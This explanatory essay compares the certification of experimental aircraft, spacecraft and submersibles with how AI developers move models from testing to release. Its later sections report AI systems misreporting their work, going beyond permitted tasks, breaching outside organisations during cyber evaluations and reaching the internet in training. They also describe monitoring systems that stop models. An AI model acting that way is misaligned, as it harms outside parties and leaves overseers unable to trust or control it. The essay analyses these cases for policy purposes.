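Suppose a pilot buys a kit for a two-seat airplane. To get an amateur-built certificate, she must show that amateurs fabricated and assembled the "major portion" of it, solely for their own education or recreation. Builders call this the 51 per cent rule. The FAA counts building tasks, not cost or weight, so she can buy the engine, propeller and instruments ready-made. If she hires a workshop to do most of the building, the airplane does not qualify, even if the workshop does a better job than she would.

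When a builder finishes her airplane, an FAA inspector, or a private inspector acting for the FAA, examines it and her building records, which usually include photographs. The inspector looks for visible faults and for evidence that she did the work. The FAA has no design standard for her airplane to meet, so nobody has to check from the design whether the wing is strong enough. The design may come from a kit company with thousands of airplanes flying, or she may have drawn it herself.

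Her certificate then starts her in phase I, the FAA's testing period. She must usually fly at least 25 hours if the FAA has certified her combination of engine and propeller, and at least 40 if it has not, or she can instead complete a set programme of test tasks. She must stay within her assigned area and may carry only people who are essential to the flight. For years, most builders therefore tested their airplanes alone. Since 2014 the FAA has allowed a suitably qualified second pilot on board, because a builder may be out of practice at flying.

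At the end of phase I, the builder herself certifies in the airplane's records that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. Certifying an airliner requires much more evidence. Forty hours without a serious fault show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such faults occur less often than about once in 13 hours. Forty hours of testing is a good way to find a leaking fuel line or an engine that overheats on a long climb, but it reveals little about metal fatigue.

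The engineer may now take a friend as a passenger. The word "experimental" must appear near each entrance in letters between two and six inches high. A placard inside warns passengers that the airplane is amateur-built and does not comply with the federal safety rules for standard aircraft. She must also tell her friend that the airplane is experimental. The friend does not need special knowledge or a reason to be on board, and does not have to sign anything for the FAA. But the engineer cannot sell sightseeing trips in the airplane.

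The airplane needs a condition inspection every year. As the builder, she can apply for a repairman certificate that lets her do this inspection herself. If she sells the airplane, this right does not pass to the buyer, who will normally have to find a mechanic or another qualified repairman to do the inspection. Buyers of used home-built airplanes often know much less about them than their builders do.

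Some of these details may differ for a certificate issued today. *FAA Publishes Order 8130.2M, Updating Guidance for Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* (AviationPros, October 2026) reports that the FAA has revised most of its standard operating limits, so a builder should follow the limits attached to her own certificate.

### Provisional certification

American law also provides a provisional type certificate for a design that has passed much of its testing but does not yet have a full type certificate. A manufacturer can apply after at least 50 or 100 hours of flying, depending on the class of certificate. It must also declare that it has found nothing that would make the aircraft unsafe within the proposed limits. A company cannot hold a provisional certificate permanently.

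The permitted uses resemble an airline's preparations for a new type of aircraft. Under eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft*, a company may use such an aircraft to train crews (including on simulated airline flights), give demonstrations to buyers, do market surveys, check equipment and do service testing. Unless the FAA specifically authorises it, the company may not use the aircraft in air transportation, which broadly means carrying the public or its goods for payment. If the manufacturer or the FAA decides the aircraft needs a change to be safe, nobody may fly it until the manufacturer has made the change and the FAA has approved it.

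Everyone on board must be told that the aircraft is provisionally certificated. The operator may carry only people with a "proper interest" in the permitted operations, or people whom both the manufacturer and the FAA have specifically authorised. This is stricter than the rule for the engineer's friend, although the FAA knows far more about the provisional aircraft. One possible reason is that a home-built airplane usually carries one or two people who know its pilot, whereas a provisional aircraft may be an airliner whose manufacturer has a strong commercial reason to fill it.

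Manufacturers have used provisional certification mainly for business jets. Gulfstream received a provisional certificate for its G650 in November 2011 and the full one in September 2012. During those ten months it could start fitting out the cabins of customers' airplanes while it completed the remaining work.

### The safety record

The most thorough study of home-built aircraft is still the one the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in 2012. Home-built aircraft made up nearly 10 per cent of the US general aviation fleet (broadly, all civil aircraft outside the airlines), but in 2011 they had about 15 per cent of its accidents and 21 per cent of its fatal accidents. On those figures, a home-built aircraft was about 2.4 times as likely as another general aviation aircraft to have a fatal accident that year. Home-built aircraft also tend to fly fewer hours a year, so the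 difference per flight hour was probably larger.

The comparison with the whole fleet is rough because the fleet includes business jets with two professional pilots, so the NTSB also compared home-built aircraft with similar factory-built ones doing similar flying. The home-built aircraft still had more than their share of accidents, and an even larger share of the fatal ones.

The NTSB's findings on causes make it harder to blame the accidents on the lack of a type certificate. Engine and fuel-system problems and loss of control in flight were by far the most common kinds of accident, and structural failures were uncommon. The pilots had at least as much total flying experience as those in comparable factory-built airplanes, but much less in the type of aircraft they crashed. Many accidents happened early in an airplane's life or soon after someone bought it second-hand. In 2011, 14 of the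 224 accidents in the study happened on a new owner's first flight. Better training might have prevented some of those without any change to the airplane.

A type certificate might still have prevented some of the engine failures, since it requires tests of the engine and fuel system that a home builder can skip. But the accident figures cannot separate the effect of certification from the effects of who flies the aircraft and how. People who build airplanes may differ from other pilots in their attitude to risk, for example. A fair test would have similar pilots make the same flights in certified and uncertified versions of one design, and no such experiment exists.

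The figures for home-built aircraft are also a poor guide to the risks of manufacturers' prototypes, which professional crews fly on deliberately hazardous tests. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 on an experimental certificate crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, while its crew practised taking off with one engine at reduced power. Both pilots and both test engineers died, but because the airplane was experimental, no passengers were on board. The NTSB found that Gulfstream had set the takeoff speeds too low and had not properly investigated two earlier incidents in which the airplane rolled without a command from the pilots.

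When the FAA adopted the MOSAIC rules in 2025, it described factory-built light-sport aircraft as a more attractive alternative to home-built ones, which have "historically seen higher accident rates," according to FLYING Magazine's *FAA Finalizes Major Overhaul of Light Sport Aircraft Rules*. The FAA hoped pilots would choose aircraft with more evidence of safety, so it allowed light-sport aircraft to be faster and heavier and to carry more people, instead of tightening the limits on home builders.

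## What happened when passengers travelled in vehicles without full certification?

Passengers have travelled in unproven vehicles on different legal grounds. NASA declared its own Space Shuttle ready for routine use. American space companies may fly anyone who signs a consent form. The owner of the Titan submersible called its customers crew. The FAA let a charity sell rides in a wartime bomber by exempting it from the usual ban. Passengers died in the Shuttle, the submersible and the bomber.

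### The Space Shuttle

NASA designed, owned and flew the Space Shuttle, which needed no certificate from the FAA or anyone else. NASA tested the engines, boosters, fuel tank and orbiter separately, then relied on analytical models to certify the complete vehicle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA broke with its earlier practice by putting a crew on the first orbital flight, in April 1981. When the fourth flight landed, on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the Shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight.

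Four successful flights are very weak evidence of safety. On their own, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 53 per cent of flights will end in disaster. NASA also had its ground tests and models, but neither of the board's two explanations for the early announcement concerned evidence. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. It was also competing with Europe's new Ariane rocket to launch satellites, and was selling launches for less than a third of their cost.

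Once the Shuttle was operational, NASA began to carry people who were not career astronauts, including a senator, a congressman and two specialists from private companies. In January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th mission, Challenger carried Christa McAuliffe, a high-school teacher. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. No one outside NASA had been required to determine which estimate was right before McAuliffe flew.

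The label also made the Shuttle harder to run safely. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that pressure to keep to the schedule led managers to accept parts that performed below specification, reasoning that earlier flights had gone well. For example, foam insulation came off the fuel tank on most flights for which NASA had pictures. In January 2003, a piece of it broke open the front of Columbia's left wing during launch. The orbiter disintegrated on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing another seven people.

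The board concluded that Columbia, on its 28th flight, was still "a developmental vehicle". In its summary, available at Spaceflight Now, the board listed the mistaken description of the Shuttle as operational among the organisational causes of the accident. FlightGlobal's Graham Warwick reported that the board also wanted NASA to recertify the Shuttle if it was to keep flying after 2010.

An outside certifier would not have been promoting a space station or selling satellite launches, and it could have asked for the evidence behind the managers' figure. It might still have given in to a president who wanted good news on Independence Day.

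### Commercial spaceflight

The FAA regulates private spacecraft, but Congress has told it to concentrate on people who are not on board. Under the FAA's launch rules, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public may not exceed one per 10,000 launches, and the risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million. The rules set no such limit for passengers.

Since 2004, Congress has barred the FAA from writing most rules for the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft. This "learning period" was meant to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, which covers events up to May 2025, says the FAA may propose such rules from 1 January 2028. Even during the learning period, the FAA can make rules after a death, a serious injury or an incident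 that carried a high risk of either, according to the Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent*.

Passengers get a warning in place of a certificate. The U.S. Code (2019) requires a company to tell each of them in writing, before taking any money, that the government "has not certified the launch vehicle as safe". The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) put this duty into effect. The regulation, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the company to:

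- describe every known hazard that could cause death or serious injury;
- say that there are hazards nobody knows about;
- give the safety record of vehicles that have carried people;
- write all this so that someone with no special training can understand it.

The passenger then gives written consent. The friend who goes up in a home-built airplane gets much less, a placard and a spoken warning.

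Space law's equivalent of the experimental certificate is the experimental permit, which lets a company fly a suborbital vehicle for research, to show compliance with the rules for a licence, or to train crews. The vehicle must stay in an operating area away from dense population, and may not carry people or property for compensation or hire. With a licence, the company can carry paying passengers once it has tested the vehicle in flight. It does not have to show that the vehicle meets a design standard for their safety. Both space and aviation law separate test flights from commercial ones, but a space company needs much less evidence to move from the first to the second.

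In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up over the Mojave Desert on a test flight after the co-pilot unlocked the movable tail too early. He died and the pilot was badly hurt, but the permit had kept passengers off the flight. The NTSB found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not ensured that the vehicle could survive a single human error, and the FAA had waived part of the analysis meant to identify such errors.

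According to the Congressional Research Service, no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight as of May 2025. This is encouraging, but there have been too few flights to show that the risk is low.

The FAA does act when a flight could endanger people who aren't on board. In July 2021, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo left its assigned airspace during its descent, with the company's founder, Richard Branson, on board. Because other aircraft might have been in its path, the FAA stopped further flights until Virgin Galactic had changed its procedures.

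### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company based in Washington State, took customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, for up to $250,000 each. On 18 June 2023 its submersible Titan imploded about an hour and a half into a dive. Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, died with a Titanic expert and three customers.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that no country had registered or certified Titan, and that no recognised organisation had inspected or classed it. In classing, the closest thing at sea to type certification, a private classification society checks a vessel's design and construction against technical standards.

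OceanGate had explained its decision in 2019 by arguing that operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea, that classing does little to prevent those accidents, and that waiting for outsiders to understand each new idea would hold back innovation. The first two points are reasonable, and the crash of the B-17 bomber that same year supports them. But Titan's failure was in its hull, which classification societies examine.

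The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, whereas most deep-diving submersibles have a steel or titanium sphere. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its designers had assumed, and so did not know how many dives it would survive. The company relied instead on sensors to detect cracking and give the pilot time to surface. The company had never shown that the warning would come early enough, and on the last dive it did not. The NTSB (2025) also found that OceanGate had misread its own sensor data.

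US law treats a submersible with even one paying passenger as a passenger vessel, which the Coast Guard must inspect. Scientific staff on an oceanographic research vessel do not count as passengers. OceanGate therefore called its customers "mission specialists" and its submersibles research vessels. Former mission specialists and employees told investigators that customers had come "purely for a ride", according to the Salina Post (2025). The Canadian investigators listed the three customers as passengers.

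OceanGate warned its customers in a waiver. David Pogue, a CBS reporter who joined an expedition in 2022, read out the waiver, which described the Titan submersible as experimental, said that no regulatory body had approved or certified it, and mentioned the possibility of death. Its wording is close to what a space company must disclose. But according to the Coast Guard report quoted in 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, OceanGate's CEO, Stockton Rush, created "a false sense of safety" by claiming large safety margins and misleading customers about testing. Customers therefore knew that Titan was uncertified but had false information about the risk.

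No government intervened. Titan had an American owner, a Bahamian operating company and a Canadian support ship, and it dived in international waters. Canada's transport department knew it was working out of St. John's, Newfoundland, but did not know it was unregistered. OceanGate fired its director of marine operations in 2018 after he raised safety concerns, and he complained to the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects whistleblowers. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that a prompt investigation of his complaint might have led the company to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans.

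The Canadian board recommended that Canada apply the international guidelines for passenger submersibles to "all human-occupied submersibles" that are registered there, use a Canadian support ship or operate in Canadian waters. The guidelines are voluntary unless a country adopts them. Companies would then have no reason to relabel passengers, since the rules would apply whatever the people inside were called. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan, Calling Implosion "Preventable"* (2025) reports that the head of the American inquiry called for stronger oversight and for clear, lawful options for operators exploring new concepts.

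### The B-17 crash

Aircraft operators have also relabelled passenger flights. The NTSB's *Enhance Safety of Revenue Passenger-Carrying Operations* (2021) found companies selling tours and mock air combat as flying lessons, which need no commercial operating certificate. In March 2018, five passengers drowned in New York's East River on a helicopter sightseeing flight that another company had treated as aerial photography. One passenger's tether had caught on the lever that cuts off the fuel, and the passengers' harnesses made it hard to get out.

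The FAA had expressly permitted the B-17 to carry its passengers. The airplane was a bomber built in 1944, and since 1994 it had held a certificate in the limited category, which did not allow paying passengers. From 1996 the FAA exempted its operator, an educational charity called the Collings Foundation, from that ban and from the requirement to hold a commercial operator certificate, so that people could experience historic aircraft in flight. By 2021 twenty operators had exemptions of this type, covering 87 aircraft.

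On 2 October 2019 ten passengers took off in a B–17G from Bradley International Airport in Connecticut. Each had donated $450, according to AOPA's *NTSB finds pilot mishandled B–17G emergency*. One of the four engines soon began to run roughly. The pilot shut it down and turned back, but a second engine on the same wing was also losing power. He lowered the landing gear too early and let the airplane get too slow. It hit the approach lights, veered off the runway into vehicles and a tank of de-icing fluid, and caught fire. Both pilots and five passengers died.

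The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* attributed the crash to the pilot's handling of the airplane, and the loss of power to poor maintenance. The pilot was also the foundation's director of maintenance and maintained the airplane on tour. Spark plugs in one engine had worn beyond the manufacturer's limits, although he had signed off an inspection of that engine less than a month earlier. The investigators found no problems with the airframe that predated the crash. Stricter approval of the design would probably not have saved anyone, but closer supervision of the operator might have.

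The exemption was supposed to provide some of that supervision. In return for lifting the ordinary rules, the FAA required the foundation to run a programme for finding and reducing risks. The foundation put a part-time volunteer in charge of it, and the local FAA office never reviewed the manual or the safety reports. The office had one inspector who answered the foundation's questions but did not inspect its flights. He died in 2017 and the office did not replace him. The foundation stopped sending emails after several went unanswered. The FAA still renewed the exemption in March 2018.

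The passengers seem to have known little of this. Several survivors said the preflight briefing left out seat belts, exits and emergency equipment, although the crew member who gave it said he had covered belts and exits. The NTSB thought people who pay for such flights are "likely unaware" that the rules are looser than for other commercial flying. An FAA exemption may even have reassured passengers, who could easily mistake it for a finding that the airplane was safe.

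In March 2020 the FAA withdrew the exemption because the foundation had not met its conditions. The agency later told its inspectors to audit all the other operators by the end of 2021.

### Informed consent

There is a good case for letting people fly in uncertified vehicles if they understand the danger. Roughly one in a hundred people who climb above base camp on Everest dies there, and few would want to ban the climb. The Alliance for Space Development argues that rockets can carry passengers only because passengers may consent to the risk, since no rocket could meet the safety rules for commercial air travel. The regulator would also have to base any rules on a handful of flights by vehicles with little in common, such as a winged craft dropped from an airplane and a capsule on top of a booster. Such rules could force every company to copy whichever design came first.

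These arguments justify a temporary arrangement better than a permanent one. If the learning period ends in 2028, it will have lasted about 23 years, nearly three times as long as Congress first intended. Companies can sell seats throughout this period, so they have little commercial reason to want it to end.

Consent also depends on passengers being told the truth. A passenger can decide whether to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, but cannot test a carbon-fibre hull to check that figure. An operator with a dangerous vehicle has the strongest reason to understate the danger. Consent therefore requires somebody independent to check the operator's claims, even if that person cannot reject the design. The space rules go some way towards this because they prescribe what a company must disclose and require it to have a licence to fly. OceanGate wrote its own waiver, and no regulator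 checked the rest of what it told customers.

Even fully informed passengers can accept a risk only for themselves. Space passengers must also waive claims against the launch company and the government, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Space Tourism* notes that their families do not have to sign a waiver and could sue after an accident.

People outside the vehicle usually haven't agreed to the risk. The B-17 slightly injured one person on the ground, and could easily have killed people in the vehicles and buildings that it and its parts struck. Columbia's debris fell over Texas and Louisiana without hurting anyone on the ground. More than 25,000 people searched for the remains (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003), and two of them died when their helicopter crashed. Eleven ships and four aircraft searched for Titan. Rescuers accept danger as part of their work,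 but they have no say in whether a company sells the trip.

The FAA protects people under the flight path by limiting the risk to the public, and these limits apply however willing the passengers are. A passenger's signature cannot protect those people, although SpaceNews once described the written warnings to space passengers as part of how the FAA protects the uninvolved public without stifling the industry. You could call the limits a form of collective consent, since elected politicians gave the FAA the power to set them. But a company must get that consent from a public body that can refuse, not from its customers.

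## What separates a test version of an AI model from a released one today?

In the United States and the European Union, the developer of an AI model decides when a test version becomes a product. The developer may have to publish or file certain documents, but no regulator has to find the model safe first. The developer also chooses the label. Some models called "preview" were released only to a limited set of partners, and others to the public.

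### The stages of a release

Developers usually widen access in four stages, although they can skip or combine them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Who decides to begin it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and automated systems | The developer |
| Outside testing | Invited specialists and government testers | The developer, by agreement with the testers |
| Limited release | Selected customers or partners | The developer, though the US government intervened in June 2026 |
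| General release | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms | The developer |

A developer's staff can start using a model long before customers see it. This carries its own risks, since staff may give the model access to code, computers and unfinished research. OpenAI therefore checks the behaviour of its most capable models before staff may use them. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls this a "blocking alignment evaluation process", where alignment means that a model does what its developer and users intend. The check resembles the experimental certificate that a prototype needs before its first flight, except that OpenAI is both the applicant and the authority. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, before widening internal use of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company also built a central system called Control Room, which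 monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

Outside testers can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to release it. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. The White House briefly considered making review mandatory in the spring of 2026, but the order it issued in June made the arrangement voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

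The step from limited to general release can take only days. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". A few days is long enough to find out whether the servers can handle the load, but too short to learn much about rare failures. By comparison, Boeing flew the 787 for twenty months before the FAA certified it.

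The developer's control has had one clear exception. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the announcements listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic later restored it to a group of US organisations with the government's approval. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, which is different from finding that it meets a safety standard.

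### "Experimental" and "preview"

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a "research preview". Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. By then, people could infer little from the label about how many people were using it.

Google used the word "experimental" in a similar way. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label to developers and paying subscribers, and within days it offered the model free to all Gemini app users. It had not yet published a model card, which describes a model and how its developer tested it. Google said that it considered the release experimental, had tested the model for safety, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April and made the model generally available in June.

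There is a reasonable case for releasing an unfinished model this way. Many users will find faults that a company's own testers miss, and a chatbot's mistakes in 2025 were rarely as dangerous as an airplane's. But an experimental aircraft must stay away from most of the public, whereas Google offered its model to everyone despite publishing less about it at first.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a limited set of partners in a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

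Even "not releasing commercially" needs qualification. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "gated research preview" but set a price for its partners of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It also committed $100 million in usage credits, so many partners would pay little or nothing at first. The partners were using the model to repair their own software more than to find out whether it worked.

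In aviation terms, Mythos Preview looks more like a restricted-category aircraft, such as a crop sprayer, than a prototype, although Anthropic did not need anything comparable to a type certificate.

The label "research preview" has been used for both a chatbot open to anyone and a model that most people could not use even if they paid. Customers therefore have to look elsewhere to find out how much testing a model has had or how widely its developer has released it.

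### One model, several versions

Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, then with versions 5.1 and 5.2. When it introduced version 5.1, it still limited access to a small set of vetted organisations.

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September 2026. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic relaxes those safeguards in Mythos for vetted defenders and researchers.

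Anthropic released one combination of model and safeguards to the public and another to selected organisations, so it is misleading to ask whether it "released" the model. The model in the public version still has the more dangerous abilities, so that version is only as limited as its safeguards are effective. A developer can change those safeguards without an inspection like the one a crop-spraying plane normally needs before it carries paying passengers.

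OpenAI sells different versions of GPT-6 Astra under the same name. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the highest on its own scale. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned three levels of access:

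- A small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by defenders admitted to a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Ordinary customers would get a version that refuses such work.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk would get a version that refuses a broader range of requests.

OpenAI noted that its published cyber test results came from the version with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers could not buy. Testing that version makes sense if the aim is to show how dangerous the model could be without its usual limits, but readers can learn little from the scores about the ordinary product. Regulators and buyers of the ordinary version would need separate results.

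### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complicated jobs on its own, but in internal tests it sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

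Cancelling the release shortly before its annual developer conference was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, and it counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But the decision concerned the public release, and a rejected model can still be useful inside the company that made it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reported that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the general-purpose model on which it builds finished versions, for later GPT-6 models.

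Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section on internal deployment. Infobae reports that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when describing its work, and that in early tests it was easier to persuade to break its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response and said it was investigating the omissions. It also restricted cyber requests more tightly, which made the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

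OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users, and then released GPT-6.2 with a fault in the same general area. That may be justified, for example if the newer fault is much milder or the extra safeguards make up for it. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for honest reporting, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it applied the same standard both times. By contrast, the FAA will not certify the 777-9 until it has approved a new engine seal, so Boeing cannot decide for itself that the old seal is good enough.

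### Tests that reached outsiders

The difference between testing and release matters more because a test can harm people other than those running it. In 2026, models being tested repeatedly reached organisations that had no part in the tests.

The best-known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. Over three days, hundreds of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had not released the model behind the incident, and OpenAI says that the model was not Astra.

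OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by immediately stopping running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

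These pauses applied to research and training but did not withdraw the models customers were already using. In 2013 the FAA did the reverse with the Boeing 787, grounding the airliners but allowing test flights.

OpenAI had a reason for treating the test version as more dangerous. It later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is the company's own finding, but it is plausible, because evaluators measuring how well a model can attack computers have to turn off the safeguards that would make it refuse. OpenAI afterwards set up a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra did not try in any of them.

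OpenAI also monitored its models less completely during research than the risk required. Before July, it concentrated on internal deployment and the training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer in a hurry to finish a model has an incentive to save that money during testing, when customers cannot see what it does.

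Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Opus 4.7, from the line Anthropic sells to the general public; Mythos 5, which it reserves for vetted partners; and an internal model. On 31 August the company said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

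The Anthropic cases show that a model's release status is a poor guide to the danger of a particular test. The danger depended on which safeguards were on and what the model could reach. An organisation affected by a test would not have been any safer just because the model had already passed the checks for sale.

More cases involving OpenAI emerged in September. Rai reports that one of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health-system database. Digital Trends reports that the Australian government and the United Nations both found that OpenAI's agents had intruded on their websites, though less extensively than at Hugging Face. Patients with records in a national health system are as clearly part of the uninvolved public as people living under a flight path, and are even less likely to know about the test.

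On 20 September, while OpenAI was still reviewing the earlier incidents, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and looking for other ways a model could get out.

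The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These incidents probably vary widely in seriousness, so the figure should not be read as 100 more cases like Hugging Face's. OpenAI also deserves credit for looking for them. But none of these organisations could have protected itself by declining to buy an unfinished model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the technology involved in the incidents at both companies as test versions.

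### What California counts as deployment

Two laws that already apply to frontier models, one in California and one in the European Union, draw a line between development and release.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part.

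The definition does not depend on whether a company calls a model experimental. If Google released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro today under that label, and the model had used enough computing power for the law to apply, Google could not wait three weeks to publish this information.

However, access for a third party does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. This exclusion makes sense for a government tester or a hired specialist, but it is harder to apply to a preview, which developers offer both to win customers and to learn from them. A company could hardly claim that a free app open to everyone was mainly for evaluation. It might have a better argument if it gave access to a few dozen partners who send back detailed reports. Mythos Preview would probably still count as deployed, because its partners used it mainly to protect their own software.

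SB 53 covers internal deployment, but more lightly than public release. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, and it does not need the state's approval to use one.

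AGORA's copy of the law also shows why many testing incidents would not have to be reported. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four parts:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
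- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage, would not meet any of the first three. It might meet the fourth if the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as attacking an outsider, but only an investigation could settle that. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting every minor fault, but the state may not hear about the near misses from which a regulator could learn most. The FAA stopped further flights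 when Virgin Galactic's spacecraft left its assigned airspace in 2021, although nobody had been hurt.

### What Europe counts as placing on the market

CSIS found that the EU AI Act generally covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The Act's main duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. As in California, a free product that its developer calls experimental can therefore be on the market.

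Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, although other EU laws still apply. The second exemption is broader because it covers companies that intend to sell the model later.

That exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. This definition is a poor fit for a cyber evaluation that was supposed to stay in a simulation, but in which the model accidentally got into somebody else's computers. It seems to have been written for planned trials, such as trying out a recruitment tool on real applicants.

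The Act's treatment of internal deployment is unclear. According to one of its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it, the duties for models should not apply to a developer's purely internal processes if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings would presumably be exempt, but one that writes most of the code for the developer's next product might not be, and nobody can be sure until a court or the European Commission decides.

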